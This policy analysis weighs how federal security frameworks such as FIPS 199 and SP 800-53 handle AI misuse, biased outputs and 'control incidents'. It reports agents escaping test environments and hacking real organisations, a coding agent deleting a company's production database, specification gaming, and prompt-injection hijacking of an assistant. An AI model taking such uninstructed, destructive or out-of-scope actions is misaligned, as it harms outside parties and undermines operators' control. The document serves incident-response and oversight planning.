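The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives its examiners similar advice. It says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. It suggests classifying risk by the potential consequences, the amount of agency transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight. FIPS 199 directly covers only the consequences, so two systems can have the same rating even if a person checks every output of one and nobody checks the other.

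NIST's January outline assumed a moderate-impact system with the whole moderate baseline in place. That is reasonable for the forecasting system and many office uses, but not for the system that sends commands, where the agency would have to start from the high baseline. That baseline adds controls such as CA-08 (Penetration Testing), AU-10 (Non-repudiation) and SC-24 (Fail in Known State). SC-24 is especially relevant because it could require the pumps to return to a safe setting after a failure. An overlay written only for moderate systems would leave the agency with these controls but no advice on how to apply them to AI.

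It would be worse if the agency gave the model write access and forgot to change the rating. An administrator can grant that access in a minute, but the next review of the rating may be months away. RA-02 (Security Categorization) is in every baseline, and an overlay could require agencies to repeat the categorization whenever a model gains a tool that can change another system. The moderate rating would then be a sensible default assumption for writing the overlay, and agencies would still rate the actual system.

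The agency could also limit what the model's commands can do. For example, the plant's controller could block a command to stop a chlorine pump unless a backup was running. The controller would still belong to a high-impact system, but the worst command it accepted from the model might do only moderate harm.

### Misuse of a model that works as designed

Suppose an employee uses an agency's chatbot to write convincing fake bank letters, then sends them to pensioners to steal their savings. The employee has not stolen, altered or blocked any of the agency's information. The NIST taxonomy covers some misuse under its fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, but FIPS 199 has no corresponding security objective.

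*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's May workshop on AI incidents, proposes two categories of incident. In an AI cybersecurity incident, an adversary compromises the security properties of an AI system. In an AI-induced incident, the harm comes instead from the system's use or failure. Its examples of malicious use include someone getting help to make a bioweapon and a state using several accounts to organise hacking.

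The boundary between cybersecurity threats and misuse is not always clear. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as a cybersecurity threat, but distilling a model to make an uncensored version as misuse. If a company copies a model through fraudulent accounts and then removes its refusals, its actions seem to belong in both categories.

Their working definition of a cybersecurity incident refers only to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The definition in federal law also includes violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies, so the fraudulent letters would be an incident under existing rules. PL-04 (Rules of Behavior), which is in every baseline, already requires users to acknowledge what they may and may not do with a system. An agency can deal with misuse by its own staff much as it deals with an employee who abuses email.

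Misuse by the public is harder to fit into these three objectives. A chatbot that gives office hours might be rated low for all three, yet the general model behind it could write the same letters for a stranger. The rating reflects what would happen if the chatbot's information leaked, changed or became unavailable, not what a stranger could produce with the chatbot. The additional danger may be small if the stranger could get the same help from a commercial model, but it would be larger if the agency had trained the model on specialist material.

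### False and biased answers without an attacker

Raunak and Cihon's examples of malfunction include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and failures in critical infrastructure. In a talk abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, lists discrimination and system failures alongside fraud, cyberattacks and privacy harm as risks that AI is changing.

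Security checks may miss such problems. Suppose 500 men and 500 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a recruitment model passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The model file matches its approved hash, the logs contain no sign of an intruder and the service has never been down. Yet 100 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Someone has to compare the results for men and women to discover this, and a security team may not have the data to do so.

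An agency could call the biased scores a failure of integrity, in the everyday sense that people cannot trust them. FIPS 199 defines a loss of integrity more narrowly, as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. The model calculated these scores as it was built to do, and nobody modified them.

Stretching the definition to cover every wrong output could also make attacks harder to find. A model that is 95% accurate on 10,000 résumés makes 500 mistakes, and a security team that had to investigate all of them could easily overlook the one an attacker caused. A limit on the overall error rate, or on the gap between groups, would be more useful than treating each mistake as an incident.

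Security and bias testing overlap, even if different teams are responsible for them. The security team needs to see the accuracy figures, because a sudden fall may be the first sign of poisoning. Whoever checks for bias needs to know whether anyone has tampered with the training data.

### Agents that exceed their limits uninstructed

The least familiar problem is an agent that does something its owner forbade even though no attacker has interfered. NIST's request for information on agent security raised the concern that even an uncompromised model could undermine confidentiality, integrity or availability through specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its owner did not intend. Raunak and Cihon put specification gaming under malfunction, outside the cybersecurity category. NIST has therefore treated the same failure both as a security threat and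 as a malfunction.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) draws the distinction more clearly by defining a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that break their operator's explicit or implicit limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The definition therefore excludes hijacking by prompt injection, in which the agent follows an attacker's instructions, and misbehaviour that someone planted as a backdoor.

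NIST, NSA and CISA use "control incident" for something an AI system does and "cybersecurity incident" for something done to a system or its information. The same event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to, the agent's action is a control incident and the break-in is a cybersecurity incident. But an agent that makes a payment or moves a machine without authorisation may cause a control incident that doesn't compromise the security of any information.

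Suppose the contracting officer's assistant sends the bid comparison to a supplier. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Hijacking.** A stranger's email contained instructions to send it.
- **Misuse.** The officer asked for it to be sent, knowing that this was against the rules.
- **Control incident.** The officer asked the assistant to clear up a question about prices, and it sent the whole document without any instruction to do so.

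In this example, the three objectives describe the harm well but not its cause. The loss of confidentiality is the same in each case, and the log entry for the outgoing message could be identical, but the agency needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat. Keeping strangers' text out of the prompt would prevent only the hijacking. Removing the assistant's ability to write to outsiders would prevent both the hijacking and the control incident, but the officer could still send the document herself.

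NSA (2026) defines control incidents slightly differently in its announcement of the guidance, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The user and the operator may be different people. If an employee innocently asks an agent for something the agency has prohibited, the action is within the user's intent but outside the operator's limits. An agency that adopts the term should decide in advance how to count such cases.

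Control incidents have already caused harm outside the companies responsible. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed over the summer of 2026 that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations. It also reports that many researchers at the leading companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. Their estimate is a guess about undetected events, so it is better evidence of poor monitoring than of how often escapes happen. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a UK government evaluation in which agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions online.

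Ordinary businesses are exposed too. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. For the customers of such a company, the loss of availability is the same as if a criminal had deleted the data.

NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but had a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If an agent tries to delete a database but lacks permission, that might count as a near-miss. A conventional security team might record only a denied request, since the control worked, but the attempt is useful evidence about what the agent could do with more access.

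### The case for one process

Many organisations would rather extend existing security rules than create new ones. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reviewed the responses to NIST's request for information, including more than 80 substantive comments. It found that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to add guidance for agents to existing frameworks, including SP 800-53. Participants in NIST's first workshop on its Cyber AI Profile also wanted to integrate AI risk into organisations' existing risk management. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category, because it can change the operational, compliance and credit risks that banks already manage.

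The best practical argument is that responders seldom know the cause when an incident begins. If the bid comparison has leaked, somebody has to stop the assistant, preserve its logs and find out who received the file, whether the cause was a hijacking, an employee or the agent itself. Two teams with separate procedures might each wait for the other, or one might restart the assistant while the other was still collecting evidence.

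Existing security controls also provide much of what is needed to handle control incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend least privilege, strict limits on network access and a way to stop agents quickly, and they link many of their recommended practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They also say operators should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. This may call for stricter settings, but it doesn't require a different kind of access control.

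A single process can cover limits that conventional security rules would not include. Under the guidance, operators should give agents clear instructions about the scope of a task and any restrictions. If an agency also makes those restrictions part of its security policy, an agent that breaks them violates the policy, which is enough to count as an incident under federal law. The agency doesn't have to prove an attack or an information leak.

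Using existing controls for safety also has an institutional advantage, because agencies already have staff, budgets and deadlines for SP 800-53 assessments. A system normally needs a security authorisation before it can operate, and agencies could easily ignore a new set of safety rules that lacked that authority. NIST has already begun to use existing controls more broadly, for example by adding wording on bias to CM-04 (Impact Analyses).

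### The case for separate safety rules

Because the requirement in CM-04 has not changed, an agency could analyse the security effects of a new recruitment model and satisfy the assessor without ever comparing the model's results for men and women. The agency could then report that it had implemented an overlay that mentions bias, even though nobody had tested for it. This is a serious objection because the security paperwork could make an unfair system look safer than it is.

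The impact rating could make the problem worse. If a system contains little sensitive information and staff can manage without it, it may get a low or moderate rating even though its ordinary answers do considerable harm. A low rating brings fewer controls. Separate safety rules could be based on the decision the system influences, such as who gets a job or a benefit, and require accuracy and fairness tests whatever the security rating.

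Reliability needs its own measurements. Wallsten and Lam report that Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, well above what current agents achieve. For an agent that sends 1,000 commands a day, 99.9% reliability means about one error a day, and 99.999% means one every 100 days. A security assessment that finds no route for an attacker doesn't measure how often the agent makes errors, so an agency that wants to let a model stop pumps needs evidence of both security and reliability.

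Anthropic and Microsoft argue that current incident rules do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Both referred to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which contains the federal definition of an incident, and to SP 800-61, NIST's incident guidance. Part of the difficulty is that the definition covers threats to information "without lawful authority". If an agency has authorised an agent to delete files and it deletes the wrong ones, lawyers could argue about whether it acted without lawful authority. The definition also covers violations of law or policy, but a mistake that broke neither could remain outside it, however much damage it did.

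The response may also require different people. A security team can replace a stolen key, but the decision to reconsider 100 rejected applicants belongs to managers and lawyers who understand hiring. Security teams also tend to restrict details of an incident while they investigate, but rejected applicants may need to hear about an unfair decision in time to challenge it.

### What NIST has learned about incidents

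In May, Raunak and Cihon said that NIST planned to start with two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and the other would recommend responses to misuse and malfunction, concentrating on national security and public safety. A biased recruitment model could fall outside both, because its bias is neither an attack nor an obvious danger to the public.

In November, NIST published its report on the workshop. The report, IR 8621, examines gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to incidents. NIST's list of future work includes resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, better monitoring and evidence collection, and more information sharing. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

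Most of this work is useful whatever caused an incident. If the officer's assistant leaks a document, for example, the agency has the logs of the assistant's tool requests, but perhaps only the vendor knows whether other customers have seen the same behaviour, so neither can investigate properly alone. An agreement about who supplies which evidence would help with a hijacking as much as with a control incident.

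Monitoring is particularly difficult. Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, told Congress in October that AI companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. The October guidance warns against relying on AI alone. An agency with a few hundred AI office assistants has an easier task than a company testing thousands of agents, and its staff could review every blocked action and a random sample of the rest.

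The evidence favours a common process for detecting, stopping and investigating incidents, with separate requirements for accuracy, fairness and reliability. The case for a common process is strongest in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows what happened. Before deployment, a security assessor may not have the right tests or the authority to reject a model for being unfair, so the case for separate requirements is strongest then. An incident record could list the objectives harmed separately from the cause, so that investigators can distinguish a leak caused by an agent's own action from an ordinary leak.

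### What happens to outsiders?

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance leaves the people and organisations that agents harm "dangerously exposed".

One of the guidance's ten practices is headed "Coordinate with Affected Parties", and others call for notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Operators should also create channels for affected third parties to report incidents and supply information. The definition of a control incident includes actions that affect an external party, and an incident's severity depends partly on its effect on external systems.

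Still, Parnes has a point that victims may not be able to rely much on these practices. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. A company that finds an intruder on its server may not know that the intruder is an AI agent, let alone whose it is, and so would not know which reporting channel to use. Unless the agent's operator notices the incident and gets in touch, the victim may have to investigate it as an ordinary break-in.

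The law may not fill the gap. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that legal liability still has important gaps, especially for model developers. Voluntary guidance could still help a victim indirectly. Wallsten and Lam expect NIST's standards to influence what courts regard as reasonable care, what insurers ask for and what the government requires of its suppliers. A victim could then point to an operator's failure to follow a widely accepted practice, even though no law required it.

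SP 800-53 has a similar gap. IR-06 (Incident Reporting) requires staff to report suspected incidents within the organisation, and the organisation to report them to authorities that it names. An enhancement in the moderate baseline, IR-06(03), adds suppliers and others in the supply chain. Neither requirement covers an unrelated company whose server an agency's agent has damaged, though other laws may require the agency to notify that company. An overlay for agents could close this gap by requiring agencies to contact any outside organisation that their agent has harmed, and to preserve the logs that the organisation will need for its own investigation.
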